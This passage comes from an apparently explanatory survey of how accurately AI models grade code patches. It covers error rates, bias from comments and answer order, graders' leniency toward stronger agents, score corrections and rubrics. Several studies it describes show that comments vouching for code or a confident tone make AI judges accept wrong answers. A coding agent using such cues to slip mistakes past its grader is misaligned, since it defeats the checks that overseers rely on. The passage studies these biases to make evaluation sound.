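The researchers suggest that human code looks less natural to a language model. Problem difficulty is another possible explanation. The human-written functions cover every problem in the set, while the correct model-written ones cover only the problems that a model solved, and judges may make more mistakes on harder problems. Comparing human and model solutions to the same problems would help separate the two explanations.

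The researchers also read 15 wrongful rejections and 15 wrongful acceptances by each judge. Hallucination was the most common cause of wrongful rejections, at 33%. It included criticizing a statement that wasn't in the function or calling a feature missing when it was there. Another 19% came from misreading a statement. Missing context caused some wrongful rejections too, but it was a bigger problem for acceptances. In 32% of the wrongful acceptances, the judge missed that the function depended on another part of the project, and in 27% the requirements were ambiguous.

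A further experiment tested whether the models still accept correct code after it is rewritten without changing what it does. The researchers took 332 correct functions that both GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo had accepted and rewrote each one, for example by turning one kind of loop into another or swapping two independent statements. GPT-4-turbo then rejected 21% of the rewritten Java functions and 36% of the Python ones. GPT-3.5-turbo rejected 46% and 54%, respectively.

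Some of these reversals may come from randomness in the judges' verdicts rather than from the rewriting. The experiment started only with functions that both judges had accepted, so any random change would appear as a rejection. The researchers don't report how often the judges changed their verdicts when asked about the original code again.

The same judges each rejected at least 88% of the functions where a tool had inserted a random bug. But GPT-4-turbo had accepted half of the failing Java functions in the main study, so random bugs were probably much easier to spot than the mistakes models make when writing code.

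### Comments, names and unused code

*Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested comments and style more directly. The study used 2,000 programs submitted to beginner programming contests, in C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go. Each language had 200 problems, each with one correct program and one that gave wrong answers. The researchers removed the original comments, then made one of six changes that didn't affect the program's behaviour. The judges included GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two sizes of Llama 3.1, and they reasoned step by step before answering.

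GPT-4o's results on the Python programs were:

| Change to the program | False rejection rate | False acceptance rate | Youden index |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 37% | 0.48 |
| Comment vouching for the code | 8% | 49% | 0.43 |
| Comment crediting an expert | 15% | 39% | 0.45 |
| Comment crediting a beginner | 20% | 29% | 0.51 |
| Comment misdescribing the task | 40% | 18% | 0.43 |
| Random letters as variable names | 13% | 45% | 0.43 |
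| One unused function | 22% | 33% | 0.45 |

The changes moved the error rates by up to 24 points, but the Youden index stayed between 0.43 and 0.51. GPT-4o still distinguished good programs from bad ones about as well as before, but it became more likely or less likely to accept both, depending on the change. Its overall accuracy hardly reflects this shift.

Other models reacted in similar ways, sometimes more strongly. A comment vouching for the code cut Claude 3.5 Sonnet's false rejection rate on Python from 36% to 17% and raised its false acceptance rate from 19% to 35%. For the larger Llama model, false rejections fell from 51% to 17% and false acceptances rose from 17% to 42%. Larger models weren't consistently less affected. Comments that misdescribed the task shifted GPT-4o's accuracy by 21 points on average, compared with 16 for the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

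The random variable names make a program harder for people to read, yet in about 80% of the cases tested they made the judges more lenient. Moon and colleagues suggest that the models may treat long names as a sign of sophistication. A single unused function had no consistent effect across the models, but adding several made Gemini 2.0 Flash more lenient. With the largest number tested, its false rejection rate fell from 20% to 11% and its false acceptance rate rose from 37% to 53%. The added functions also made the programs much longer, so the experiment can't separate a preference for complexity from a preference for length.

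Of these changes, the misleading comment is probably the most relevant to ordinary patches. A developer can fix a line but leave the comment above it describing the old behaviour. The diff would show that comment as an unchanged line, and a grader might wrongly conclude that the fix is incorrect. Contest programs are short and have no earlier version, so how often this happens with real patches is unknown.

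Moon and colleagues tried to reduce the bias by having Gemini 2.0 Flash write test cases before judging the Python programs. On unaltered programs, this raised the false rejection rate from 20% to 36% and lowered the false acceptance rate from 37% to 30%, so the Youden index fell from 0.43 to 0.34. Misleading comments added 3 points to the false rejection rate, compared with 11 under the original prompt. A comment claiming that the code was correct still added 7 points to the false acceptance rate, compared with 12 originally.

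A likely reason is that the model wrote the tests but didn't run them, so it still had to predict each result by reading the program, with the same comment in view. If the comment suggests the code is correct, the model may predict that the tests would pass. Running the tests would avoid this problem.

Another option is to remove the comments before grading. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured how this affects accuracy when the comments aren't misleading. Twelve models chose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a programming problem, averaging 70.3% accuracy with comments and 69.3% without. The paper calls this decline significant, but it is only one point, and two of the models, including Claude Sonnet 4, did slightly better without comments. Removing comments from a patch could reduce accuracy more, because a comment may explain why an odd-looking change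 is necessary.

Keeping the text that the coding model wrote around its solution raised the judges' average accuracy to 71.4%, although Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly worse. Higher accuracy doesn't mean that judges accept more code. In *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026), judges accepted answers less often when text surrounded the code, though this wasn't a controlled test.

### Comparing two answers

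Some AI judges compare two answers instead of accepting or rejecting a single patch. Such a judge can correctly choose the better of two wrong answers, so its accuracy can't be converted into a false acceptance rate. Jiang and colleagues tested 26 judges on 5,352 pairs in which exactly one answer was correct, showing each pair in both orders. The answers were solutions to contest problems, repairs of failed solutions, or test cases.

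Models that reason at length before answering did best. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the correct solution 82% of the time and the correct repair 85% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which doesn't reason this way, scored 58% and 66%. Guessing would score 50%.

Swapping the order of the two answers changed some judges' accuracy by up to 14 points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was more accurate when the correct answer came second, so it favoured the second answer. Qwen3-32B favoured the first when comparing solutions and the second when comparing repairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least affected. Averaging over both orders keeps this preference from distorting a benchmark score, but it doesn't help someone who asks only once. A user can ask in both orders and treat the result as undecided if the judge's choice changes.

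Jiang and colleagues also had ten of the models score each solution separately, from one to five. About half of the pairs tied. QwQ-32B, for example, gave the correct solution the higher score in 46% of pairs and the lower score in 7%, and tied the rest. Breaking the ties at random would make it 69% accurate, compared with 77% when it saw both solutions together. Comparing solutions therefore helps a judge notice small differences, but a grader deciding whether to accept a single patch has nothing to compare it with.

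Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, used the same pairs to study notes about the answers. They left the code alone and added a short description of each answer to the prompt, such as a remark about its tone, its level of detail or its source. The description that they expected to be more attractive always went with the first answer. For pairs of solutions, a remark that the first answer had a confident tone had this effect:

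| Judge | Note | Accuracy when the first answer is correct | Accuracy when the second is correct | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | None | 61% | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Confident tone | 93% | 8% | 51% |
| Qwen3-4B | None | 68% | 75% | 71% |
| Qwen3-4B | Confident tone | 76% | 67% | 72% |

With the note, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B chose the first answer more than 90% of the time, whether or not it was correct. This is less alarming given that the model was barely better than chance without the note, so almost any hint could change its choice. Qwen3-4B was a better judge, and the note moved its accuracy by about 9 points in each direction. But it gave a usable verdict on only 49% of these pairs. The accuracy figures leave out the rest, where the model often ran out of space before reaching a verdict.

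Both are very small models, so results for a larger commercial model would matter more. Zhao and colleagues report figures for an unnamed version of GPT, but these can't be treated as independent evidence. In all 33 cases (11 kinds of note on three tasks), the change in overall accuracy matches Qwen3-4B's to the hundredth of a percentage point. Two different models would not match this closely by chance, and Zhao and colleagues don't explain it.

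The study also suggests that repeatability can be a poor measure of a grader's quality. When Qwen2.5-Coder-3B judged the same pair of solutions twice without a note, it made the same choice 59% of the time. With the remark about tone, this rose to 86% because it chose the first answer almost every time. Coding agents often finish with a confident message about their own patch, and reading it could similarly make a grader more consistent without making it more accurate.

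## Why a grader's error rate depends on whose patch it reads

A grader can make errors at very different rates on patches from different coding agents, even if its model and prompt stay the same. When a team uses a grader to decide which of two versions of an agent is better, the new version might score higher because it fixes more bugs, or because the grader misses more of its mistakes.

Li studied this problem in September 2026, using graders that saw only the project's name, the issue and the patch.

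### Three graders and 35 agents

Li took patches for the same 250 issues from each of 35 entries on the public SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. Every entry ran mini-SWE-agent, a simple program that lets a language model work on a project through shell commands, but the models, settings and releases of the program varied. The weakest entry resolved 20% of the issues and the strongest 78%, according to the projects' tests.

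The plan included a fourth grader, Claude Opus 5.5, but it stopped returning verdicts after seven eighths of the patches. The main results therefore cover three graders and 8,743 patches, with the test results as reference labels:

| Grader | Median false acceptance rate | Range across agents | Median false rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 7.5–95.0% | 9.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 9.5–90.0% | 13.1% |
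| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 2.0–69.0% | 22.2% |

Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini accepted two thirds of a typical agent's patches that failed the tests. GPT-6 Sol accepted fewer wrong patches but rejected more correct ones. The results differed much more between agents than between graders. GPT-5 mini, for example, accepted fewer than one in ten of one agent's wrong patches and nine in ten of another's. Chance exaggerates these extremes somewhat, since the strongest agent had only about 56 wrong patches.

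### Comparing agents on the same issue

The agents failed on different issues, so these rates don't yet show that a grader treats agents differently. A strong agent fails mainly on hard issues, where graders may misjudge any agent's patches more often.

Li found that graders accept wrong patches more often on issues that fewer other agents solved. Based on a line fitted to the data, the graders' false acceptance rates are 38 to 48 percentage points higher on issues that no other agent solved than on issues that all the others solved. Li had predicted the opposite, based on earlier results for web-browsing agents.

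Li controlled for issue difficulty by comparing agents that had failed on the same issue. Suppose four agents all submit wrong patches for one issue, and the grader accepts the first agent's patch and one of the other three. The first agent's acceptance rate on that issue is 100%, compared with 33% for the others, a difference of 67 percentage points. Averaging these differences over every issue the first agent failed shows whether the grader is unusually lenient with that agent's mistakes.

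The graders were still more lenient with stronger agents. By this measure, false acceptance was 21 to 26 points higher for the stronger half of the agents than for the weaker half. The rank correlation between an agent's success rate and the leniency it received was 0.76 to 0.87, depending on the grader (1 means the two rankings are identical). Graders also accepted more of the stronger agents' correct patches, but this increase was smaller than the increase in false acceptance. They were therefore worse at telling good patches from bad ones when the agent was stronger.

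Weak agents sometimes submit empty patches, but this explains little of the correlation. The pool contained 271 empty patches, and all three graders rejected every one. Excluding them lowered the average correlation only from 0.82 to 0.78.

Li also shuffled each grader's verdicts among patches that addressed the same issue and had the same test result. This leaves the issues' difficulty and the agents' success rates unchanged but breaks any link between a verdict and the agent that wrote the patch. None of 200 shuffles produced a correlation as strong as the real one.

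### Why a strong agent's mistakes could be harder to see

Research outside programming has found the same pattern. In *Variation in Verification* (2025), Zhou, Xu and colleagues had 15 models check one another's answers to questions with known solutions. One checker, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong maths answers from the small model Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. This comparison used only problems that every model had got wrong at least once. *Hard2Verify* (2025) reports a similar difference on difficult, open-ended mathematics.

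Zhou and colleagues attribute this to differences in the mistakes that weak and strong models make. Weak models often contradict themselves or make other errors that show on the surface. A strong model is more likely to make one mistake early and then reason consistently from it, so the answer looks sound. When another model checked the answers for surface errors, it found fewer in the stronger models' answers.

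The same may be true of patches. The Django fix with a lowercase `\z`, for instance, fails because of one character. A weaker agent might edit the wrong file, which a grader could notice from the issue alone. Li didn't classify the mistakes in the patches, so this explanation is untested for code.

### A second set of agents

After completing the main analysis, Li used the same graders, prompt and 250 issues to repeat it with eight leaderboard entries based on OpenHands, another open-source coding agent. These entries resolved between 50% and 73% of the issues.

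Among wrong patches for the same issue, graders accepted those from the four stronger agents 18 to 28 percentage points more often than those from the four weaker ones. The average rank correlation between an agent's strength and how often graders accepted its wrong patches was 0.94. Only 4 of the 40,320 possible orderings of the eight agents would give a correlation at least this strong in either direction.

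This makes it unlikely that the pattern is specific to mini-SWE-agent. It is weaker evidence about other projects, because the follow-up used the same issues. Li also planned the follow-up after seeing the first results, though before reading the new verdicts.

### The agent's closing message

Strong agents might also describe their work more persuasively in their closing messages. The graders in the main study didn't see these messages, so the messages can't explain the main result, but showing them might have made it worse.

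Li tested whether an agent's closing message affects how often graders accept incorrect patches, using 2,100 patches from 21 agents. Each grader judged every patch three times: alone, with the agent's own closing message, and with a message the same agent had written about a different issue. The agent's own message changed the false acceptance rate by −1.5 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash, −0.5 for GPT-5 mini and +0.6 for GPT-6 Sol. None of these changes is distinguishable from zero, and the data are hard to reconcile with an average increase of more than about 3.5 points. The unrelated message made no clear difference either.

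By contrast, comments vouching for the code made graders more lenient in Moon and colleagues' study, but those comments were inside short contest programs and the graders were older models. The null result covers only a short message shown beside a patch, so a grader that reads the agent's full record of its work might react differently.

### How version-dependent error distorts a comparison

Suppose a team grades an old and a new version of its agent on the same issues. Let *p* be the share of issues that a version really solves, *a* the grader's false acceptance rate on its patches, *r* the false rejection rate, and *J* the Youden index, 1 − *a* − *r*. The grader accepts the correct patches it doesn't reject, plus some of the wrong ones, so the share it accepts is:

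$$q = p(1 - r) + (1 - p)a = a + Jp$$

If the error rates are the same for both versions, *a* cancels when the team subtracts one score from the other:

$$q_{new} - q_{old} = J(p_{new} - p_{old})$$

The shrinkage part of the error makes an improvement look smaller than it is but does not change its sign. With a Youden index of 0.25, a real improvement of 4 points looks like 1 point.

If the error rates differ, the new version's score also contains an extra amount, δ:

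$$q_{new} - q_{old} = J_{old}(p_{new} - p_{old}) + \delta$$

$$\delta = (a_{new} - a_{old})(1 - p_{new}) - (r_{new} - r_{old})p_{new}$$

The first term of δ counts the extra wrong patches that the grader accepts because it is more lenient with the new version. The second subtracts the extra correct patches that it rejects. Together they make up the version-dependent error, which can be positive or negative and, unlike shrinkage, doesn't disappear when the two versions are equally good.

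For example, suppose the old version solves 600 of 1,000 issues and the new version solves 620. On the old version's patches, the grader has a false acceptance rate of 60% and a false rejection rate of 15%, so its Youden index is 0.25. The table compares a grader whose error rates stay the same with one whose false acceptance rate rises to 70% for the new version:

| | Old version | New version, same error rates | New version, 70% false acceptance |
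|---|---|---|---|
| Issues solved | 60% | 62% | 62% |
| Patches accepted | 75% | 75.5% | 79.3% |
| Apparent improvement | | 0.5 points | 4.3 points |

In the last column, shrinkage reduces the real improvement of 2 points to 0.5, and version-dependent error adds 3.8 points (10% of the 380 wrong patches). If the new version had instead solved only 580 issues, a real decline of 2 points, the grader would have accepted 78.7% of its patches, and the team would have seen an improvement of 3.7 points.

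Even a good grader can make the worse of two similar versions look better. In an example from *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026), the new version succeeds on 65% of tasks, a real gain of 2 points over the old one. If the grader's false rejection rate is 3 points higher for the new version, its results show a loss of 0.25 points. These figures imply a Youden index of 0.85 for the old version, far higher than any of the three graders achieved on code.

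### Twenty real upgrades

Before seeing any verdicts, Li chose 20 pairs of successive releases from the 35 agents. Twelve were model upgrades, such as from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, and the others changed the settings, the agent program or the model variant. In half of the pairs, the two releases' test results differed by less than 5 points. With three graders, this gave 60 comparisons.

The graders misestimated the difference between releases by 3.8 points on average and by 11.6 at worst. Version-dependent error favoured the new release by an average of 6.8 points. Shrinkage offset about 4 of those points, so the graders overstated the improvement by 2.8 points on average. Version-dependent error was statistically detectable in 32 of the 60 comparisons (53%), compared with about 1% in a simulation without any such error.

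A team might adopt a new version if the 95% confidence interval for the improvement lies entirely above zero. By this rule, the tests supported 9 of the 20 upgrades and were inconclusive about the other 11. In 8 of the 33 comparisons involving those 11, the grader supported an upgrade that the tests couldn't confirm. In 3 other comparisons, the grader missed an improvement that the tests detected.

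Five of the eight unconfirmed upgrades came from just two pairs:

| Change | Difference by tests (95% interval) | Difference by graders |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to a high-effort setting and a newer agent program | −0.4 points (−5.2 to 4.4) | 8.0 (GPT-5 mini) and 9.6 (GPT-6 Sol) |
| Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.0 points (−1.2 to 8.9) | 10 to 16 (all three) |

The graders were too confident in the eight declarations, though not necessarily wrong. In six of them, including all three for Opus 4.5, the new version also scored higher on the tests, but not by enough to rule out chance.

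The graders' decisions differed from the tests' in 11 of the 60 comparisons (18%). A simulated grader with the same average accuracy, but an error rate that didn't depend on the version, differed in about 33%, mainly because shrinkage hid real improvements. Most of the 20 changes were improvements, so the real graders' leniency towards stronger agents partly made up for the shrinkage. A team can't count on this, because the same leniency would hide a decline or exaggerate a change that made no difference.

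The graders were better at ranking all 35 agents, with a rank correlation of 0.71 to 0.79 between their order and the tests'. But a good overall ranking is little help when two versions are close. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) showed this with 25 customer-service agents built on 14 models from six providers. The AI grader's ranking had a correlation of 0.94 with the ranking from an automatic check of the results. The grader rated the worse agent higher in fewer than 1% of pairs that were far apart, but in 31% of pairs whose success rates differed by less than 10 points. Tests have trouble with close pairs too. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026) found that many small differences on SWE-bench's leaderboard are statistically unresolved.

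### When the grader applies a different standard

In the study's coding comparisons, no grader confidently declared an upgrade where the tests showed a clear decline. Li did find such a reversal in a second dataset, where two models acted as customer-service agents for a shop. A check of the shop's database showed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 9 points more often than GPT-4o, but the grader, GPT-6 Sol, rated GPT-4o 17.8 points better.

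The cause seems to have been one rule in the shop's policy, which barred agents from using a tool and writing to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke the rule in every conversation, while GPT-4o broke it much less often. The database check didn't cover the rule, but the grader's prompt made following the policy a condition of success. GPT-6 Sol cited the rule in about a third of its rejections of Claude's successful conversations and in none of its rejections of GPT-4o's.

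A grader that penalizes unrelated edits could distort a comparison of coding agents in the same way. If a new version of an agent tidies more unrelated code than the old one, the grader will have a higher false rejection rate on the new version's patches, even when all its fixes work.

### Correcting scores with the old version's error rates

A team that has already tested the old version's patches knows the grader's error rates on them. It might use those rates to correct the new version's score, by rearranging the formula for the share of accepted patches:

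$$\hat{p}_{new} = \frac{q_{new} - a_{old}}{J_{old}}$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It works if the error rates haven't changed. In the numerical example, the grader whose error rates stay the same accepts 75.5% of the new version's patches, so the correction gives (0.755 − 0.60) / 0.25 = 62%, which is the true success rate.

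If the error rates have changed, the score *q* also contains δ, and the correction divides that by the Youden index as well:

$$\hat{p}_{new} = \frac{a_{old} + J_{old}\,p_{new} + \delta - a_{old}}{J_{old}} = p_{new} + \frac{\delta}{J_{old}}$$

In the example with 70% false acceptance, the corrected success rate is (0.793 − 0.60) / 0.25, or 77.2%. The correction increases the version-dependent error from 3.8 points to 15.2. The new version now appears to be 17.2 points better than the old one, although the real improvement is 2 points. The correction also removes the shrinkage, but that shrinkage is small when the two versions are close.

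The same thing happened in the real comparisons. When Li corrected the new versions' scores with the old versions' error rates, the average error rose from 3.8 to 19.5 points, and the error grew in 59 of the 60 comparisons. In 35% of cases, the corrected success rate fell below 0% or above 100%, so the study had to set it to the nearest of those limits.

The correction increases the average error partly because it also magnifies random error in the measured rates. In simulations without version-dependent error, the correction multiplied the average error by 1.7, compared with 5.2 in the real data. The increase also varies by grader. Claude Opus 5.5's average error rose only from 3.5 to 5.2 points on the patches it had graded.

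Other kinds of tasks show the same problem. The correction made errors about four times as large for the customer-service agents and about 1.5 times as large for web-browsing agents. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) used one set of measured error rates to correct two models' scores on biology questions. One model was 4.8 points more accurate than the other. Two graders put it about 12 points behind before correction, and 22 and 33 points behind afterwards, with confidence intervals that excluded zero. Both graders had a Youden index below 0.2 on the more accurate model's answers.

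Fiedler recommends measuring the Youden index separately for each model and checking whether the two values differ. Correcting each score with its own error rates avoids the problem in principle, but small samples make the result imprecise. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), separate corrections reduced an apparent gap of 11.3 points to 3.2, while the gap according to the reference model was 7.0. The corrected interval included zero, so the researchers couldn't tell which side was ahead.

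### What the grader adds to a paired audit

To measure the grader's error rates on the new version's patches, a team has to run tests on some of them, and it can use those results to compare the versions directly. In a paired audit, the team picks issues at random and tests both versions' patches for each one. An issue scores 1 if only the new version solves it, −1 if only the old version does, and 0 otherwise. The average score estimates the improvement in solve rate.

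The grader can still help, because it has read the patches for every issue. Let $\bar{D}$ be the average score from tests on the audited issues, and $\bar{Z}$ the average of the same score computed from the grader's verdicts. The combined estimate is:

$$\bar{D}_{audited} + \lambda(\bar{Z}_{all} - \bar{Z}_{audited})$$

The term in brackets shows whether, by the grader's judgments, the audited issues favour one version more than the whole set does. Because the team picked the audited issues at random, this term is zero on average, even if the grader is biased. The weight λ sets how much the grader's judgments count. This method is called prediction-powered inference.

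Li simulated audits of 80 issues on the 20 pairs. With tests alone, the 95% confidence interval was 14.9 points wide on average. Adding the grader at a well-chosen weight narrowed it by about 5%, to 14.2 points, but adding it at full weight widened it to 19.8 points. The intervals from tests alone and from the well-chosen weight contained the true difference about 94% of the time, compared with 80% for intervals based on the grader alone.

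The gain is small because two versions of an agent mostly solve the same issues. Only the issues where their results differ affect the comparison, and in these pairs that was 10% to 28% of them. If ρ is the correlation between the grader's score for an issue and the true score, the grader multiplies the effective size of the audit by at most:

$$\frac{1}{1 - \rho^2}$$

The median correlation was only 0.21, and the average multiplier was 1.08, so an 80-issue audit with a grader was about as informative as an 87-issue audit without one. Averaging the verdicts of all three graders raised the multiplier to 1.15 but required three times as much grading.

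An audit of this size often can't settle a close comparison anyway, because its interval extends about 7 points either way and half of the real differences were smaller than 5 points. Li calculates how many issues a team would need to audit for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference, assuming the two versions' results differ on a quarter of issues. To find out which version is better on a fixed set of 500 issues, the team would need to audit 305 without a grader, or 276 with one whose correlation is 0.46. To find out which will be better on future issues, it would need 778 without a grader, or 613 with one. The three coding graders' correlations were typically well below 0.46.

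### Whether the tests were right

All these error rates are calculated as if the tests were always right, so some apparent false acceptances may be working patches that a test wrongly failed.

To estimate how often this happened, Li had another model, GPT-5.5, re-examine 489 patches. It saw the issue, the developers' fix, their tests and the patch, but not the test results or the graders' verdicts. Li told it to accept a patch that would fail only because a test required details missing from the issue.

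| Patches re-examined | GPT-5.5 disagreed with the tests |
|---|---|
| Failed the tests, but most graders accepted them | 41 of 175 (23%) |
| Passed the tests, but most graders rejected them | 86 of 175 (49%) |
| Failed the tests, and all graders rejected them | 2 of 69 (3%) |
| Passed the tests, and all graders accepted them | 2 of 70 (3%) |

By this account, about a quarter of the apparent wrong acceptances and half of the apparent wrong rejections were actually mistakes in the labels. GPT-5.5 attributed 18 of the 41 disputed failures to overly specific tests. The disputed passes could be due to weak tests, like those that Yu and colleagues found in SWE-bench. But GPT-5.5 may also make the same mistakes as the graders, in which case it would agree with them even when the tests were right.

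Adjusting for the disputed labels lowered the graders' average false acceptance rates by only 2 to 4 points, to between 34% and 57%. The adjustment removes a disputed failure from both the count of wrong patches and the count of those wrongly accepted, so the rate changes less than a reader might expect from the 23%.

Bad labels could also produce the main finding. Suppose a test for a hard issue requires a function name that the issue never mentions. A strong agent may fix the bug but fail the test because it used a different name, while a weak agent fails because its patch doesn't work. A good grader would accept the first patch and reject the second, and Li's method would count this as leniency towards the stronger agent. Comparing agents on the same issue doesn't prevent this, because both patches fail the same test.

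There is evidence that hard issues more often have tests that could reject correct patches. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) examined 2,001 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection of issues for training coding agents, and AI reviewers judged that 55% had such tests. In the original collection, the share was 74% for tasks that models never solved and 20% for those they sometimes solved. Human labels for the same pool gave 61% and 21%. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had a model check 55 wrong Django patches from SWE-bench Verified. It classified 32 of them as failing a test for behaviour that the issue didn't require.

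If this explained the leniency towards strong agents, GPT-5.5 should have disputed more of their failed patches, but its dispute rate had almost no correlation with an agent's success rate (−0.003). Adjusting for the disputed labels also hardly changed the correlation between success rate and false acceptance. Both results count against the explanation, but the check covered at most five accepted failures per agent and relied on one model's judgments.

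Human reviewers could give a better answer. Li prepared the 489 patches for two people to judge without seeing the earlier verdicts, but the study was published before either had judged any. The closest human evidence is a set of expert labels for the web-browsing agents' 1,106 attempts. All 15 automatic graders accepted the strongest agent's failures more often than other agents' failures on the same tasks, by an average of 5 points, and the weakest agent's failures less often, by an average of 7 points. This agrees with the results for code, but there were only four agents, so it could be a coincidence.

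Even with perfect labels, the study couldn't show that making an agent stronger causes graders to miss more of its mistakes. The agents differed in their models, settings and release dates, and probably in the length and style of their patches, and any of these might influence a grader. A controlled experiment could vary one of these features at a time across patches with the same mistake and check whether the verdict changes. But a team comparing two versions gets a distorted score whichever feature is responsible.

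## Giving the grader more context, a rubric or the means to run code

Many of a grader's errors come from missing information, but showing Amazon's critic more of the code around each change made almost no difference. Graders have benefited more from a correct fix to compare with, a list of what the fix must do, and the results of running the program.

### A reference patch

A reference patch gives the grader one correct solution, which can reveal a case that the candidate patch doesn't handle. In *CodeJudge*, Tong and Zhang (2024) tested this on programming exercises, and their judge was right 81% of the time on average with a reference solution and 73% without one.

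The Linux kernel benchmark *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* uses Gemini 3 Flash to compare an agent's patch with the developers' fix. The model judges nine times whether the two are equivalent, and the majority verdict is used. To count as equivalent, they must have exactly the same structure and logic, though variable names may differ.

The researchers tested this judge on 79 patches that people had compared by hand in an earlier study. It agreed with them on 71, or 90%:

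| | People: equivalent | People: different |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: equivalent | 20 | 3 |
| Judge: different | 5 | 51 |

If "equivalent" counts as correct, the false acceptance rate is 6%, the false rejection rate is 20% and the Youden index is 0.74. The researchers picked Gemini 3 Flash because it did best of four models on these same patches, so its accuracy on new patches may be slightly lower. The other three models each agreed with people on 68 or 69 patches.

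These rates measure how well the judge recognizes equivalence, but a valid patch doesn't have to be equivalent to the developers' fix. On the full benchmark of 534 bugs, Claude Opus 4.5 stopped the crash in 74% of cases but produced an equivalent patch in only 20%. The share of valid patches is between those figures. If every patch that stopped the crash were valid, a grader that required equivalence would wrongly reject 73% of them. The real rate must be lower, because some patches only suppress the crash, for example by returning early so the faulty code never runs.

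For each of their 200 patches for SWE-bench Verified, Ugare and Chandra asked whether it behaved the same way as the developers' fix, which is a less strict question than whether the two had the same logic. Opus 4.5 read both patches and reached 86% accuracy. A program that measured only how similar their text was reached 73%, even with the best possible cutoff.

They also built a harder set of 170 pairs, including pairs that looked alike but had different test results. On this set, their template for tracing the code raised accuracy from 78% to 93% on equivalent pairs, but only from 79% to 83% on non-equivalent pairs. The template therefore helped more with avoiding false alarms about harmless differences than with catching real ones. Grading with the template took 28 steps per pair on average, compared with 10 without it.

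### A rubric written from the repository

A new bug has no reference patch. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, had an AI agent explore the project and write a rubric instead. The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, could search and read the code but had no access to the hidden tests, the developers' fix or the project's history. It wrote requirements of four kinds:

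- File change: the edits are small, in the right place and sufficient.
- Spec alignment: the patch does what the issue asks.
- Integrity: the patch doesn't weaken tests, restructure code broadly or add needless dependencies.
- Runtime: the code should behave as intended and avoid obvious errors when it runs.

Each requirement has a weight *w* from 1 (nice to have) to 3 (essential). GPT-5 then reads a patch and gives each requirement a mark *s* of 1 if the patch meets it and 0 if not. The patch's score is the weighted average:

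$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

A patch can fail an essential requirement and still get a high average score. Sonnet's rubrics had about 20 requirements. If their weights add up to 40, a patch that fails only one essential requirement scores 37/40, or 0.93. In part of their analysis, the researchers counted any score of at least 0.7 as an acceptance, so this patch would be accepted. A designer could prevent this by rejecting any patch that fails an essential requirement, but then one mistaken requirement would be enough to reject a correct patch.

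The scores separated patches that passed the tests from those that failed fairly well. Passing patches mostly scored between 0.85 and 1, while failing patches often scored around 0.4 to 0.5. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) was 0.886, meaning that a randomly chosen passing patch had an 88.6% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen failing one. Random scoring would give 50%. The paper doesn't give false acceptance and false rejection rates for any cutoff.

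The researchers also had each method choose one of 16 patches for every problem in SWE-bench Verified. The table shows how often the chosen patch passed the tests:

| Method of choosing | Patches by Qwen3-32B | Patches by Qwen3-Coder |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Model reads the issue and patch | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Agent writes tests and runs them | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Agent writes its own fix for comparison | 35.0% | 49.6% |
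| Agent writes a rubric | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Perfect choice | 51.4% | 65.6% |

Grading with a rubric scored 3.5 to 4 points higher than reading the patch alone. Much of this gain came from giving Sonnet, which wrote the rubrics, access to the project. When it wrote them from the issue alone, results fell by 1.4 points for Qwen3-Coder and by 4.0 for Qwen3-32B, which then did no better than with no rubric. Rubrics written without access tended to be vague, with requirements such as changing the file that handles a feature, while those written with access named the class and the file.

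Writing a rubric cost about 25 cents per issue, compared with about 50 cents for writing tests, and grading each patch against the rubric cost another 0.3 cents. A strong model matters more for writing the rubric than for applying it. Rubrics by the best models led to a correct choice about 54% of the time for Qwen3-Coder's patches, compared with about 43% for rubrics by Qwen3-32B. Replacing GPT-5 with the smaller GPT-5-mini as the judge lowered the result by less than 2 points.

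A rubric can also reveal faults that tests miss. Matplotlib, a Python plotting library, could crash when saving a figure with a small inset chart because a layout function received no renderer, the object that draws the figure. Qwen3-32B's patch returned a box of zero size whenever the renderer was missing. The patch stopped the crash and passed the tests, but it made the layout ignore the inset. The rubric required the inset to keep its position and size, so the patch lost points.

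The same rubric also required the patch to fix the bug by setting a particular variable before the size calculation. A patch that obtained a renderer some other way would lose points even if it placed the inset correctly. Google's developers deleted this kind of requirement from their draft rubrics.

For a sample of 100 problems, GPT-5 classified the requirements failed by patches that passed the tests but scored below 0.7. It classified 54% of them as useful, most often because the patch had missed the root cause or an edge case. The other 46% were classified as not useful, for instance because they demanded one specific fix or repeated another requirement. GPT-5 had also graded the patches, so it may have counted some of its own grading mistakes as useful.

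The developers' own fixes averaged only 0.82 against Sonnet's rubrics. They lost points mainly on the file change criteria, which could be too specific about where to edit. AI-written patches that passed the tests also lost points on these criteria for editing too much.

### Several strategies or several votes

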